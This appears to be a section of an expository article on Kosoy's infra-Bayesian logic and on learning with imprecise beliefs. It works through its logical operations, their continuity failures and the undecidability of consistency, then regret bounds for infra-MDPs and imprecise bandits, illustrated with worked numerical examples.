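Ordinary logic can treat a statement as the set of outcomes in which it is true, so "and" is intersection and "or" is union. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian logic uses beliefs in place of these sets. "The ball is red" becomes the sharp belief on red, and "the coin is fair" becomes an ordinary probability distribution. "And" is still intersection, but "or" is the convex hull of the union, which adds all mixtures of the members. For sharp beliefs, both operations agree with ordinary logic.

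Kosoy's version uses the homogeneous ultracontributions from the previous section, which are sets of measures of mass at most 1. "True" is the set of all such measures, and "false" is the set containing only the zero measure. One statement implies another when its set lies inside the other's. For example, "heads has probability 0.5" implies "heads has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6".

The logic has no negation. "The coin is not fair" would have to allow probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for heads, and therefore their even mixture, which is a fair coin. The distributive law also fails. For example, "the coin is fair, and it lands heads or tails" differs from "the coin is fair and lands heads, or the coin is fair and lands tails". The first is the fair coin, with mass ½ on each side. In the second, "fair and heads" allows a mass of at most ½ on heads and none on tails, and "fair and tails" allows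 at most ½ on tails and none on heads, so their mixtures have a total mass of at most ½. If the loss is 1 whichever way the coin lands, the worst-case loss is 1 for the first statement and ½ for the second. The logic also can't have the usual kind of "if … then" connective, because that would force the distributive law to hold.

### Theories as hypotheses

Kosoy wanted to use infra-Bayesian logic as a language for hypotheses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, describes environments by computer programs and favours short ones, but programs can run forever, and no computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists infra-Bayesian logic as one possible starting point for a more efficient language.

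A theory is a list of statements that must all be true, and a model is a choice of spaces and beliefs that makes them true. If the vocabulary has symbols for the initial state and for the effect of each action, every model of the theory describes an environment. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a 2023 article to which Kosoy contributed ideas, gives an example with two states, A and B. Each step swaps the state, but the swap fails with an unknown probability of at most 1/3. The statement for a step from A is "certainly B, or B with probability 2/3", and the mixtures in "or" supply every probability in between. Starting from A, the probability of B lies in these intervals:

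| Step | Probability of B | Length of the excluded part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2/3, 1] | 2/3 |
| 2 | [0, 5/9] | 4/9 |
| 3 | [8/27, 1] | 8/27 |
| 4 | [0, 65/81] | 16/81 |

The agent never observes which state it is in, so its ignorance grows at every step.

A simplicity prior can give a theory of l bits a weight proportional to 2⁻²ˡ. At most 2ˡ theories have that length, so their combined weight is at most proportional to 2⁻ˡ, and the sum over all lengths is finite. Kosoy would also allow a theory to introduce abbreviations, because spelling out every repeated term can make it exponentially longer. The prior excludes theories that have no model. If a theory has several models that predict different things, the prior can either exclude it or join the predictions with "or", which turns a vague theory into a vague hypothesis. Ordinary probability distributions have no comparable logic. If each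 distribution is treated as a set with one member, two different distributions have no member in common, and the set of their mixtures is not a single distribution.

### What "false" requires

With credal sets, "and" sometimes has no result, as with the interval [0.2, 0.6] for the probability of heads and the single probability 0.9. Ultracontributions always share at least the zero measure. In this example they share more, namely every measure with at most 0.6 on heads and at most 0.1 on tails. The worst-case loss is

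0.6·ℓ(heads) + 0.1·ℓ(tails).

The total mass is 0.7. The missing 0.3 is the probability of Nirvana, where the loss is 0, and it equals the distance between 0.9 and the nearest probability in the interval. So two statements that disagree slightly give a slight contradiction. The result is exactly "false" only when the statements have no possible outcome in common, as with "heads is certain" and "tails is certain".

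The smaller measures also weaken "and" when the statements are compatible. For the three-colour urn, the credal sets for "exactly a third are red" and "exactly a third are black" together guarantee ⅔ for a bet that pays 1 on red or black, as the fifth section showed. As ultracontributions, both statements contain the measure with mass ⅔ on yellow and none elsewhere. It is what remains of an urn with a third red and two-thirds yellow after dropping the red part, or of one with a third black and two-thirds yellow after dropping the black part. The bet's worst-case loss is then ⅔, so the guarantee is only ⅓, no better than with either statement alone.

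### Where "and" is continuous

Infra-Bayesian logic also has a higher-order version, in which statements can be about other statements. "And" then becomes a function that takes two beliefs and returns a third. Kosoy's definition requires such functions to be continuous, so if two sequences of beliefs converge, their conjunctions must converge to the conjunction of the limits.

Conjunction is not continuous for credal sets, even for a coin. The statements "heads has probability 0.5" and "heads has probability 0.5 + 1/i" have no distribution in common for any finite i, but they become the same statement as i goes to infinity. Conjunction is continuous for ultracontributions, which can contain measures with total mass below 1. The two statements then share a measure with mass 0.5 on heads and 0.5 − 1/i on tails, and its total mass, 1 − 1/i, approaches 1.

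The same reasoning works for any finite set of outcomes. If a measure p belongs to the limits of both sequences, then each sequence contains measures that approach p. Taking the smaller of the two masses at every outcome gives a measure that is no larger than either, so it belongs to both beliefs. This measure also approaches p.

With infinitely many outcomes, the smaller of the two masses can be 0 at every outcome. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* gives an example in which the outcomes are the numbers between 0 and 1. For each i ≥ 2, it takes the conjunction of certainty of ½ − 1/i and certainty of ½ + 1/i. These beliefs put their mass on different points, so their conjunction is "false". As i grows, both converge to certainty of ½, whose conjunction with itself is certainty of ½. If the loss is 1 everywhere, the worst-case loss of the conjunction is therefore 0 for every i, but the worst-case loss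 of the conjunction of their limits is 1.

Two other operations jump in the same way.

- **"For all".** Consider the statement "for every x from 0 to 1, the point (x, y) lies on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1/n)". No y satisfies it for any n, but in the limit the segment is flat and y = 0 does.
- **Pullback**, which the logic uses to substitute one expression into another. Let a function send negative numbers to 0 and leave the other numbers from −1 to 1 unchanged. Certainty of 1/n pulls back to certainty of 1/n, whereas certainty of 0 pulls back to complete ignorance about a number from −1 to 0.

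"Or" and "there exists" are continuous.

In the online discussion following Rogers (2022), *Infrabayesianism*, Kosoy wrote that cohomogeneous beliefs, which are ultracontributions in another notation, admit a continuous conjunction. This is true for finite sets of outcomes but not in general, as the 2023 counterexample shows. Kosoy has since corrected the original sketch of the logic to say that conjunction is discontinuous except on finite sets.

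Restricting the logic to finite sets doesn't fix the higher-order version, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs about even a single coin, so a statement about beliefs concerns an infinite space. First-order logic on finite sets works, and it can express the example with states A and B. In a 2023 overview, Kosoy calls the first-order version fully defined but less natural for describing environments.

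Allowing discontinuous functions doesn't work either, because substituting in one step or in two can then give different results. Let f send numbers below 1/3 to 0, those from 1/3 up to 2/3 to 1/2, and the rest to 1. Let g send numbers below 1/2 to 0 and the rest to 1. Pulling "the result is at most 1/2" back through f followed by g in one step gives "x is at most 1/3". Pulling it back through g first gives "below 1/2", which becomes "at most 1/2" because beliefs must be closed. Pulling that back through f gives "x is at most 2/3".

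### An attempted repair

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* tries to make "and" continuous by adding measures of smaller mass at nearby outcomes to every belief. If a belief contains certainty of x, it must also contain a mass of 1/(1 + d) at each outcome at distance d from x. In general, a belief that contains θ must also contain every measure θ′ such that

θ′(1 + f) ≤ θ(1 + f)

for every nonnegative function f whose values at two outcomes never differ by more than the distance between them.

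In the counterexample, ½ is at distance 1/i from both ½ − 1/i and ½ + 1/i. A mass of 1/(1 + 1/i) at ½ now belongs to both beliefs. This mass is 2/3 for i = 2, 10/11 for i = 10 and 100/101 for i = 100, so the conjunction approaches certainty that the point is ½, as it should. The article proves that "and" is continuous for these beliefs on every compact space with a distance.

The repair limits which losses an agent can use. For example, if outcomes 0 and 1 are at distance 1, the set of measures for certainty of outcome 1 now includes one with mass ½ on outcome 0. If the loss is 1 on outcome 0 and 0 on outcome 1, an agent certain of outcome 1 has a worst-case loss of ½ instead of 0. The added measures are harmless only for losses of the form 1 + f, or their multiples.

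Pullback is also a problem, because pulling back one of the new beliefs can give a set that lacks some of the required nearby measures, which then have to be added again. Substitution then works only if functions never stretch distances. For example, halving a number and then doubling it, with a cap of 1, returns the original number, so pulling back certainty of 0 through both functions should change nothing. Certainty of 0 allows a mass of at most 3/5 at 2/3. But pulling it back through doubling allows a mass of 3/4 at 1/3, and halving sends 2/3 to 1/3, so pulling the result back through halving allows a mass of 3/4 at 2/3.

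If functions may not stretch distances, "and" is not allowed. Again take outcomes 0 and 1 at distance 1, and start with three measures: one puts mass ½ on outcome 0, one puts ½ on outcome 1, and one puts ½ on each. Each measure generates a belief once the nearby measures are included. The third belief is at distance ½ from each of the others. Its conjunction with itself contains a measure of mass 1, but the conjunction of the other two contains only measures of mass at most 1/3. So changing the inputs to "and" from two copies of the third belief to the other two beliefs moves the inputs by ½ and the result by at least 2/3. Replacing 1 + f with c + f for a constant c larger than 1 reduces the stretching but doesn't eliminate it. The article finds no working semantics for the higher-order logic and leaves open whether the obstacles are technical or reflect a deeper problem.

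### Affine beliefs and the consistency problem

In the 2022 discussion, Kosoy mentioned a different possible advantage of affine beliefs: they might admit efficient algorithms. A theory is consistent if it has a model. The simplest, propositional version of the logic has only variables, "true", "false", "and", "or" and judgements that one statement implies another. In classical logic, checking consistency is NP-hard even with this vocabulary, because requiring "a and b" to be false and "a or b" to be true makes b the negation of a. Kosoy conjectured that for affine beliefs, an algorithm can check consistency in time polynomial in the length of the theory.

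Since unions don't preserve the affine type, "or" has to mean the smallest affine belief that contains both. This allows three statements a, b and c of which any two have a false "and" and a true "or". Classically this is impossible, since b and c would both be the negation of a and therefore equal. For a coin, let a, b and c be the beliefs that the probability of heads is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. No two of them have a distribution in common, so their "and" is false. The smallest affine belief containing any two is complete ignorance, so their "or" is true.

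As evidence, Kosoy considered a similar logic in which each statement denotes a linear subspace of a finite-dimensional vector space V. "False" is the subspace {0}, "true" is V, "and" is the intersection, and "or" is the sum, the smallest subspace containing both. The proposed test gives each statement a number x between 0 and 1, which stands for its share of the dimensions of V, and requires that

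- x(false) = 0 and x(true) = 1;
- x(a) ≤ x(b) whenever a implies b;
- x(a and b) + x(a or b) = x(a) + x(b).

These conditions form a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Before solving it, the algorithm adds judgements that follow from the given ones. For example, if a statement implies both a and b, the algorithm adds that it implies "a and b".

Suppose a theory requires "a and b" to be false and "a or b" to be true. The program becomes x(a) + x(b) = 1. One solution is x(a) = 1/3 and x(b) = 2/3, which matches a line and a plane in three-dimensional space that meet only at the origin. If the theory also includes the judgements that a implies b and b implies a, it has no model, because a and b would be the same subspace, which would have to be both {0} and V. Without the preparatory step, x(a) = x(b) = 1/2 would still solve the program. With it, a implies "a and b",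 which is false, so x(a) = 0. Similarly, x(b) = 0, so the two can't add up to 1.

Every model gives a solution, because the dimensions of two subspaces add up to the dimension of their intersection plus that of their sum. So if the program has no solution, the theory is inconsistent. Kosoy conjectured the converse, that every solution comes from a model. A solution in fractions can be scaled up to whole numbers, which are candidate dimensions. Kosoy argued that a typical choice of subspaces with these dimensions should satisfy all the conditions at once, but did not have a full proof.

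That direction is false. Herrmann, Tsukamoto and Ziegler (2016), in *On the consistency problem for modular lattices and related structures*, had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether a list of such equations has a solution in the subspaces of some real vector space of finite, nonzero dimension. An algorithm can set up and solve Kosoy's linear program for any theory, so the program can't be a correct test. The proof starts from the undecidable problem of whether a list of equations has a nontrivial solution in some finite group, and translates those equations into equations between subspaces. Five variables are enough for undecidability. The undecidability also implies that no computable function of a theory's length bounds the dimension of its smallest model.

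A theory modelled on the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points and seven lines, shows the failure directly. Let a, b, c and d be four subspaces such that any three of them are independent and add up to V. Define

- e = (a or b) and (c or d);
- f = (a or c) and (b or d);
- g = (b or c) and (a or d);

and require that g imply "e or f". In three dimensions, a, b and c can be the coordinate axes and d the line through (1, 1, 1). Then e, f and g are the lines through (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The plane containing e and f also contains their difference (0, 1, −1), but not (0, 1, 1), so the requirement fails. The same calculation rules out every real vector space except {0}. In arithmetic modulo 2, however, −1 equals 1 and the requirement holds. The dimensions of that model solve the linear program, with 1/3 for each of the seven lines, so the test accepts a theory that has no real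 model.

The undecidability result removes the evidence for Kosoy's conjecture about affine beliefs but doesn't refute it, because vectors in a subspace can have negative entries and probabilities can't be negative. But affine beliefs that all contain the uniform distribution correspond exactly to linear subspaces, because one can subtract the uniform distribution from every member. If a theory could force all its beliefs to share a distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability, the undecidability would carry over.

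Deciding what follows from a theory is at least as hard as deciding whether the theory is consistent, because a theory is inconsistent exactly when "true = false" follows from it. For the subspaces of finite-dimensional complex vector spaces, *A Note on the "Third Life of Quantum Logic"* (2019) reports that no algorithm can decide whether one equation follows from others. For higher-order infra-Bayesian logic, Kosoy's best guess is that a program could eventually confirm every case in which a statement doesn't follow from a theory, but not every case in which it does.

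In a 2023 overview, Kosoy still mentioned hints that the propositional logic might be easier than its classical counterpart, but called the matter unclear. Work Kosoy has posted since then includes a thesis on infra-Bayesian bandits and a paper with Appel on robust decision making, both in learning theory.

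## Why did learning theory turn back to crisp and then affine beliefs?

Kosoy's thesis and the paper with Appel both use credal sets, although Kosoy and Appel had developed the more general types years earlier. One reason is that an agent that learns by trial and error collects rewards over many steps, and only a crisp belief lets it plan one step at a time without tracking its past rewards.

### Past rewards and the discount factor

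Agents usually value later rewards less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. If an agent receives r now and the rest is worth f from the next step onwards, the total is r + γf. Under a crisp belief,

h(r + γf) = r + γh(f),

so the agent can work out the value of the future first, then multiply by γ and add r.

The cohomogeneous belief from the light example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Call the two worlds x and y, so that

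h(f) = min(f(x), f(y)/9 + 8/9).

Suppose f is 1 in x and 0 in y. Then h(f) = 8/9, and with r = 0.2 and γ = 0.5 the step-by-step calculation gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 8/9 ≈ 0.644. Applying h to the total, r + γf, gives min(0.7, 0.2/9 + 8/9) = 0.7.

The difference can reverse a choice. If the agent can have a sure 0.95 instead of f, the sure payoff is better when judged alone (0.95 against 0.889) but worse when judged as part of the total (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675 against 0.7). World y affects the value only when the payoff in x is close to 1. The total is at most 0.7, so y does not affect its value.

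Rewriting the equation in terms of losses shows which half of it fails. The belief becomes max(ℓ(x), ℓ(y)/9), and the total loss is 0.3 + 0.5ℓ, where 0.3 is the loss the agent has already taken. The 0.5 can be factored out of the maximum, but the 0.3 can't be pulled out, because y has mass 1/9 and so only a ninth of every loss there counts, including past losses. With a homogeneous belief and payoffs, the discount also comes out and the past reward doesn't. With a C-additive belief, the past reward comes out and the discount doesn't.

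If the equation holds for every r and f, even for a single γ, the belief must be crisp. Setting f = 0 gives h(r) = r, which makes the belief C-additive. Setting r = 0 gives h(γf) = γh(f), so h(af) = a·h(f) for a = 1/γ, 1/γ², 1/γ³ and so on. These factors grow without limit, so the second section's argument for b = 0 applies.

An agent with a wider belief can still plan, but it has to treat its accumulated reward as part of its situation. Two agents in the same place with the same prospects may then need different plans because one has earned more so far.

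### Infra-MDPs

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of decisions over time. The current state and the agent's action determine a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. An infra-MDP replaces that distribution with a credal set K(s, a), from which nature may choose differently at every step. The value of a state is then

V(s) = the highest value over actions a of r(s, a) + γ·h(V),

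where h is the worst-case expectation over K(s, a).

Suppose a working machine can run fast, for a reward of 1, or slowly, for 0.6. At each step, it breaks down permanently with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 if it runs fast and between 0.1 and 0.2 if it runs slowly. A broken machine earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Breaking down is always bad, so the worst-case probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. If V is the value of a working machine at the next step, running fast is worth 1 + 0.45V and running slowly is worth 0.6 + 0.72V.

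| Steps left | Run fast now | Run slowly now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | fast |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.32 | fast |
| 3 | 1.653 | 1.644 | fast |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.79 | slow |
| No end | 1.96 | 2.14 | slow |

Each row uses only the better value from the row above. An agent that used the midpoint of each interval, 0.3 and 0.15, would always run the machine fast, which it would value at 2.70, compared with 2.55.

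*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, the fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, develops this theory under the name supra-MDP. When the number of steps is finite, its algorithm computes an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time left. When the number of steps is infinite and the discount factor is constant, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the state, such as running the machine slowly in the last row.

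The credal sets can come from deliberately leaving out detail. Suppose the breakdown risk depends on wear, so a full model would need a state for every degree of wear. Merging these states into a single "working" state gives an interval of risks. The true risk always lies in this interval, so the value of 2.14 is still guaranteed in the full model. If the agent sees only part of the state, the crisp version of the process can represent every crisp hypothesis about how observations respond to a policy, so the state-based format loses no generality.

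### Regret against a worst-case value

Planning assumes that the agent knows the credal sets. A learner has to find them out, and regret measures how much this costs. Let v be the best worst-case value that an agent could secure if it knew the true hypothesis. Over N rounds,

regret = N·v − the lowest expected total reward that nature can impose within the true hypothesis.

In the first section's example, the two slot-machine arms have success probabilities in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8], so v = 0.4. An agent that earns 0.4 per round has no regret, even if the other arm would have paid 0.7 every time. If a learning algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than N, its average reward is at least v in the long run.

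This standard is less pessimistic than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret against every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or better. If "at least 0.3" and "at least 0.5" both hold for an arm, the learner averages about 0.5 or more.

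Brittany Gelb's 2025 introduction to credal sets and learnability, the third part of the same sequence, extends a classical result to crisp hypotheses. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor, has regret that goes to zero against every hypothesis as the discount factor approaches 1. If a countable class is learnable, an agent that maximises its prior-weighted worst-case value also learns it, provided the prior gives every hypothesis some weight.

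In the comments, readers asked why an agent would put probabilities on hypotheses when the truth lies outside all of them. Kosoy replied that the class probably contains a coarser description of the truth. One can start from a simplicity prior that no computer could use and replace each hypothesis with a manageable credal-set version. The prior then mainly determines how much regret the agent will tolerate on complicated hypotheses.

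### Bandits with unknown credal sets

That result gives no bound on how fast an agent learns. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves explicit rates for a setting without states. On each round the agent picks an arm, nature picks any distribution from that arm's credal set, and the agent sees the outcome. Nature's choice may depend on the whole history and the current arm. The agent doesn't know which credal set belongs to each arm, but it knows a class of hypotheses that contains the correct assignment.

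One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of trips on the third road and the average number of leisure trips are unknown constants. The split of leisure trips between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and the city makes no assumption about it.

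Suppose the averages are 0.5 for trips on the third road and 0.6 for leisure trips, counted in some large unit, and that a driver who meets a red light waits for half its length on average.

| Lights for leisure drivers, in minutes | Total waiting if all go to the beach | Total waiting if all go to the cinema | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 red and 2 green at both crossings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
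| Beach: 1 red, 3 green; cinema: 3 red, 1 green | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The even setting is better in the worst case. To find this out, the city has to learn two numbers but never has to predict the split. Ordinary stochastic bandit theory doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed distribution for each arm, and the split changes. Adversarial bandit theory allows the rewards to change, but with infinitely many arms it requires the reward to vary regularly from arm to arm. That may not hold here, because drivers might abruptly switch roads when a light exceeds some length.

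The two averages are linear equations, so the city's belief is affine. In general, Kosoy describes a hypothesis by a vector θ of unknown parameters. The credal set of arm x contains every distribution whose mean outcome y satisfies

F(x, θ, y) = 0,

where F is linear in θ when y is fixed and linear in y when θ is fixed. The equations can differ from arm to arm, but the same θ appears in all of them, so pulling one arm gives information about others. With finitely many outcomes, y can simply be the list of their probabilities. The theory also requires the reward to be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too fast.

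Conditional probabilities fit this form too. For example, a doctor prescribes treatments to a patient with three symptoms, A, B and C. The chance of A depends on the treatment in a known way, except for an unknown number specific to the patient. The same is true of the chance of C given A and B. Nobody can predict B, so the hypothesis places no condition on it. Repeated zero-sum games are similar. The opponent's move takes the place of B, and the chance of winning is unknown for each pair of moves.

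### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), works in cycles and keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that the data have not yet excluded.

1. Among the hypotheses in the confidence set, find the one with the highest worst-case value, and select its best arm.
2. Pull this arm repeatedly and average the outcomes. Stop when the average is precise enough to shrink the confidence set substantially in some direction.
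3. If the cycle took τ pulls, discard every θ that is further than η/√τ from the parameter vectors that fit the average exactly. The number η sets how cautious the algorithm is.
4. Start again with the smaller set.

In the city, the most optimistic hypothesis is one with very little traffic. If it predicts 0.2 leisure trips and the average settles near 0.6, the third step removes it.

Choosing the optimistic hypothesis is safe in either case. If the average outcome fits it, the reward is about as high as that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least the true v, so the agent has little or no regret. If the average doesn't fit, the agent discards the hypothesis.

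### What the regret bound depends on

With a suitable η, the regret after N rounds is at most of the order of

(R/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√N + D_Z²·C,

up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√N, and the number of arms, which may be infinite, doesn't appear.

- D_Z is the dimension of the space that contains θ.
- D_W is the number of independent equations for each arm.
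- C is the difference between the highest and the lowest reward.
- R limits how far errors spread. If the average outcome is off by δ, the corresponding error in the parameters is at most Rδ.
- S measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes.

The definition of S uses points that solve the equations but aren't possible outcomes, for example because one probability is negative. Each such point has a ratio, which is its distance to the nearest possible outcome divided by its distance to the nearest one that also solves the equations. S is the lowest such ratio over all points, arms and hypotheses. A single equation for the probability of an event, such as "exactly a third are red", has S = 1.

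The equation p(yellow) = ε·(p(black) − p(red)) from the fifth section has a smaller S. Its solutions form a line that runs close to the edge where yellow has probability 0. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the three probabilities, S = 2ε/(1 + ε).

| ε | S | 1/S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 500.5 |

The bound grows in proportion to 1/S. It becomes useless as ε goes to 0, which is also the limit in which the belief stops being affine.

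The regret grows only like the logarithm of N if the hypotheses are separated by a positive gap g. This means that whenever a hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one but recommends an arm that is not the best under the true one, the mean outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm are at least g apart. The learner can then detect a wrong recommendation after a limited number of pulls, because nature cannot choose mean outcomes for that arm that fit the wrong hypothesis.

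Kosoy also proves lower bounds that hold for every algorithm. In a bound that grows like √N, the coefficient must grow at least in proportion to D_Z, at least like the cube root of R, and faster than any power of 1/S with exponent below ½. The thesis leaves open whether D_W is necessary.

### Why equations are easier to learn than inequalities

The proof uses the affine assumption to shrink the confidence set. While the agent pulls one arm, nature may change the distribution every round, but each distribution satisfies the same equations, so the average outcome comes close to satisfying them too. For a given average, the equations are linear in θ, so the values of θ that satisfy them form a subspace, and the surviving hypotheses lie in a thin slab around it. The stopping rule in step 2 guarantees that each cycle leaves the confidence set with at most 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of its previous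 volume. After enough cycles the set is almost flat in some direction. The same argument then applies to the remaining directions, at most D_Z times in all.

Data rule out far fewer hypotheses when the hypotheses are inequalities rather than equalities. If an arm draws red 60% of the time, "red has probability exactly θ" fits the data only for θ near 0.6, while "red has probability at least θ" fits for every θ up to about 0.6. Nature can satisfy an inequality without being near its boundary, so the data may not show where the boundary is.

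Kosoy's lower bound for S makes this concrete. Each hypothesis is a direction u in D-dimensional space, each arm is a direction x, and the usual outcome is a point v in the unit ball with reward x·v, the inner product. There is also a rare outcome with reward 0, whose odds are

α(1 − 2u·v)/(1 − α),

where v is now the average of the usual outcomes. Odds can't be negative, so u·v ≤ ½. For a tiny α the rare outcome hardly ever happens, and although the belief is affine, this inequality is in practice all the agent can observe.

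The best arm is the direction opposite to u, and it guarantees a reward of about −½. If the agent's arm x is more than 60° away from it, nature can answer with v = −x, which gives a reward of −1. This rules out at most the directions u within 60° of v, about 20% of all directions in four dimensions and 6% in ten. With α = 1/N, the regret of any algorithm, averaged over u, grows at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 1/3 for D = 4, 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101, so in high dimensions the agent barely learns. Kosoy concludes that one can't simply replace the affine sets in this theory with arbitrary convex ones.

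The restriction also applies to what the agent observes. If it sees only a reward between −1 and 1, an affine condition on the mean reward either fixes it or leaves it unconstrained, so it cannot express "the mean reward is at least 0.4". The traffic example has the same problem if the city records only total waiting time, because the average waiting time under the uneven lights can be anything from 0.7 to 1.3, and that interval is not affine. The theory therefore lets the agent observe outcomes richer than the reward, such as trips per road.

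### General credal sets again

Appel and Kosoy drop the affine assumption. Their models can assign any credal set to each action, and they ask which classes of models an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than T^q over T rounds, for some q below 1.

Their answer depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which extends a coefficient that Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary probabilistic models. Suppose the agent currently predicts outcomes with an estimated model M. The agent cannot easily distinguish M from a model that makes similar predictions for the actions it takes, so it should choose actions that would lose little if such a model were true. The coefficient is the largest expected loss under any model within an average distance ε of M, when the agent chooses its actions to make that loss as small as possible. "Fuzzy" means that more distant models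 still count, with less weight.

Distance here is asymmetric. The distance from a prediction of 0.5 for some event to the credal set [0.2, 0.6] is 0, because the set allows 0.5, but the distance from the set to the prediction is positive, because the set also allows 0.2. A vague model can match many precise ones, and data that fits a precise model will never refute a vague model that contains it.

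The class is learnable in this sense if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate well enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The upper and lower bounds on the exact rate still don't match.

For estimation, Appel and Kosoy use an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits when the market's odds lie outside the model's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. The bettor for a true model therefore can't keep profiting, which limits how often the odds can be far from that model. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overestimates the reward. Without the pessimist, the market could predict 0.9 round after round for an arm that yields 0.8, and the bettor for the true model "at least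 0.7" would never profit, because 0.9 is consistent with that model.

For Kosoy's affine bandits, the method improves the dependence on the dimension from D_Z² to D_Z, matching the classical rate for linear bandits. Its application to infra-MDPs shows that inequalities needn't be an obstacle. With S states (S no longer denotes the sine), A actions and episodes of H steps, its regret over T episodes is of order H·√(S³AT) for arbitrary credal sets, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), though it allowed a wider range of rewards.

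Appel and Kosoy do this by learning less than the full credal sets. For each step and state, a simplified model has one recommended action and a lower bound on the average, when the agent takes it, of the reward plus some function of the next state. It doesn't constrain the results of other actions. Every infra-MDP has such a model that is true whenever the original is, and low regret on that model implies low regret on the original. One can see why from the recursion. For the machine that runs forever, the bound would be that running slowly yields at least 2.14 on average, counting the reward and the discounted value of the next state. An agent that knows this doesn't need the breakdown probabilities.

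However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting was an open question in 2025. The 2026 paper by Kosoy and Pathak on the tractability of robust bandits also uses credal sets.

### Sharp hypotheses

Some learning problems need no probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that assign each situation a set of possible labels. For example, the syntax of a programming language determines which symbols may come next but not how likely each is. In the 2020 classification, a nonempty finite set of allowed labels is a sharp belief.

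The learner also predicts a set of labels, which is correct if it contains the label that occurs and none that the true hypothesis forbids. If the learner includes a forbidden label, it doesn't find out, because it can't distinguish a label that never appears because it is forbidden from an allowed one that happened not to come up.

This makes learning harder than with ordinary labels. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and 1,000 hypotheses, and each hypothesis requires the label 1 in one particular situation and allows both 0 and 1 everywhere else. To avoid hidden mistakes, a learner has to predict "only 1" in every situation where it hasn't yet seen a 0, and each 0 it sees there excludes just one hypothesis. In the worst case it makes 999 mistakes, while ordinary online learning with 1,000 hypotheses never requires more than 9 mistakes.

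Kosoy proves that only three growth rates are possible, up to logarithmic factors. Depending on the class, the number of mistakes in N rounds stays below a constant, grows like √N or grows like N. Ordinary online learning has only the constant and linear cases.

### Choosing a type by purpose

Some recent work on learning goes beyond credal sets. The fifth part of the 2025 sequence, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, uses transitions more general than crisp ones for an agent that repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem and its variants. In these problems the agent can act against a prediction, and measures of mass below 1 represent the resulting contradictions, as in the sixth section.

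In the 2022 online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy compared the types by their uses. Physicalism seemed to work better with cohomogeneous beliefs than with crisp ones. The first results in learning pointed towards affine beliefs. In logic, cohomogeneous and affine beliefs each had an advantage, with the qualifications given in the previous section. Kosoy wrote that it wasn't clear which infradistributions the theory needs, and added, "Maybe some synthesis is possible, but at present I don't know."

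The 2025 results weaken the case for affine beliefs as the natural limit of learning, because they cover arbitrary credal sets when there are few states and actions. Part of that case remains, because Kosoy's lower bound still applies when there are infinitely many arms and the outcomes have many dimensions.

Narrowing the type also has drawbacks. An agent restricted to crisp beliefs loses the update rule of the fourth section, because updating usually produces a belief of a wider type. The learning algorithms do without it by discarding whole hypotheses and choosing complete policies in advance. Restricting the agent further to affine beliefs also rules out mixtures, unions and the merging of outcomes, because these operations don't always preserve the type. For example, an agent that randomises between two arms and forgets which one it pulled can end up with a belief that isn't affine.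 In Kosoy's treatment of zero-sum games, the outcome therefore includes the move that the agent drew.

Richer outcomes can often make up for this loss. For example, the interval [0.2, 0.6] for the probability of heads is not affine, but it can come from a switch with two positions, one that makes heads 20% likely and one that makes it 60% likely, with no information about how the switch is set. The joint belief about the switch and the coin is affine because it consists of two equations for conditional probabilities, and ignoring the switch gives back the interval. The same construction works for every credal set on finitely many outcomes that has finitely many corners. It helps a learner only if the learner sees the switch, since a learner that sees only the coin still has to learn an inequality.
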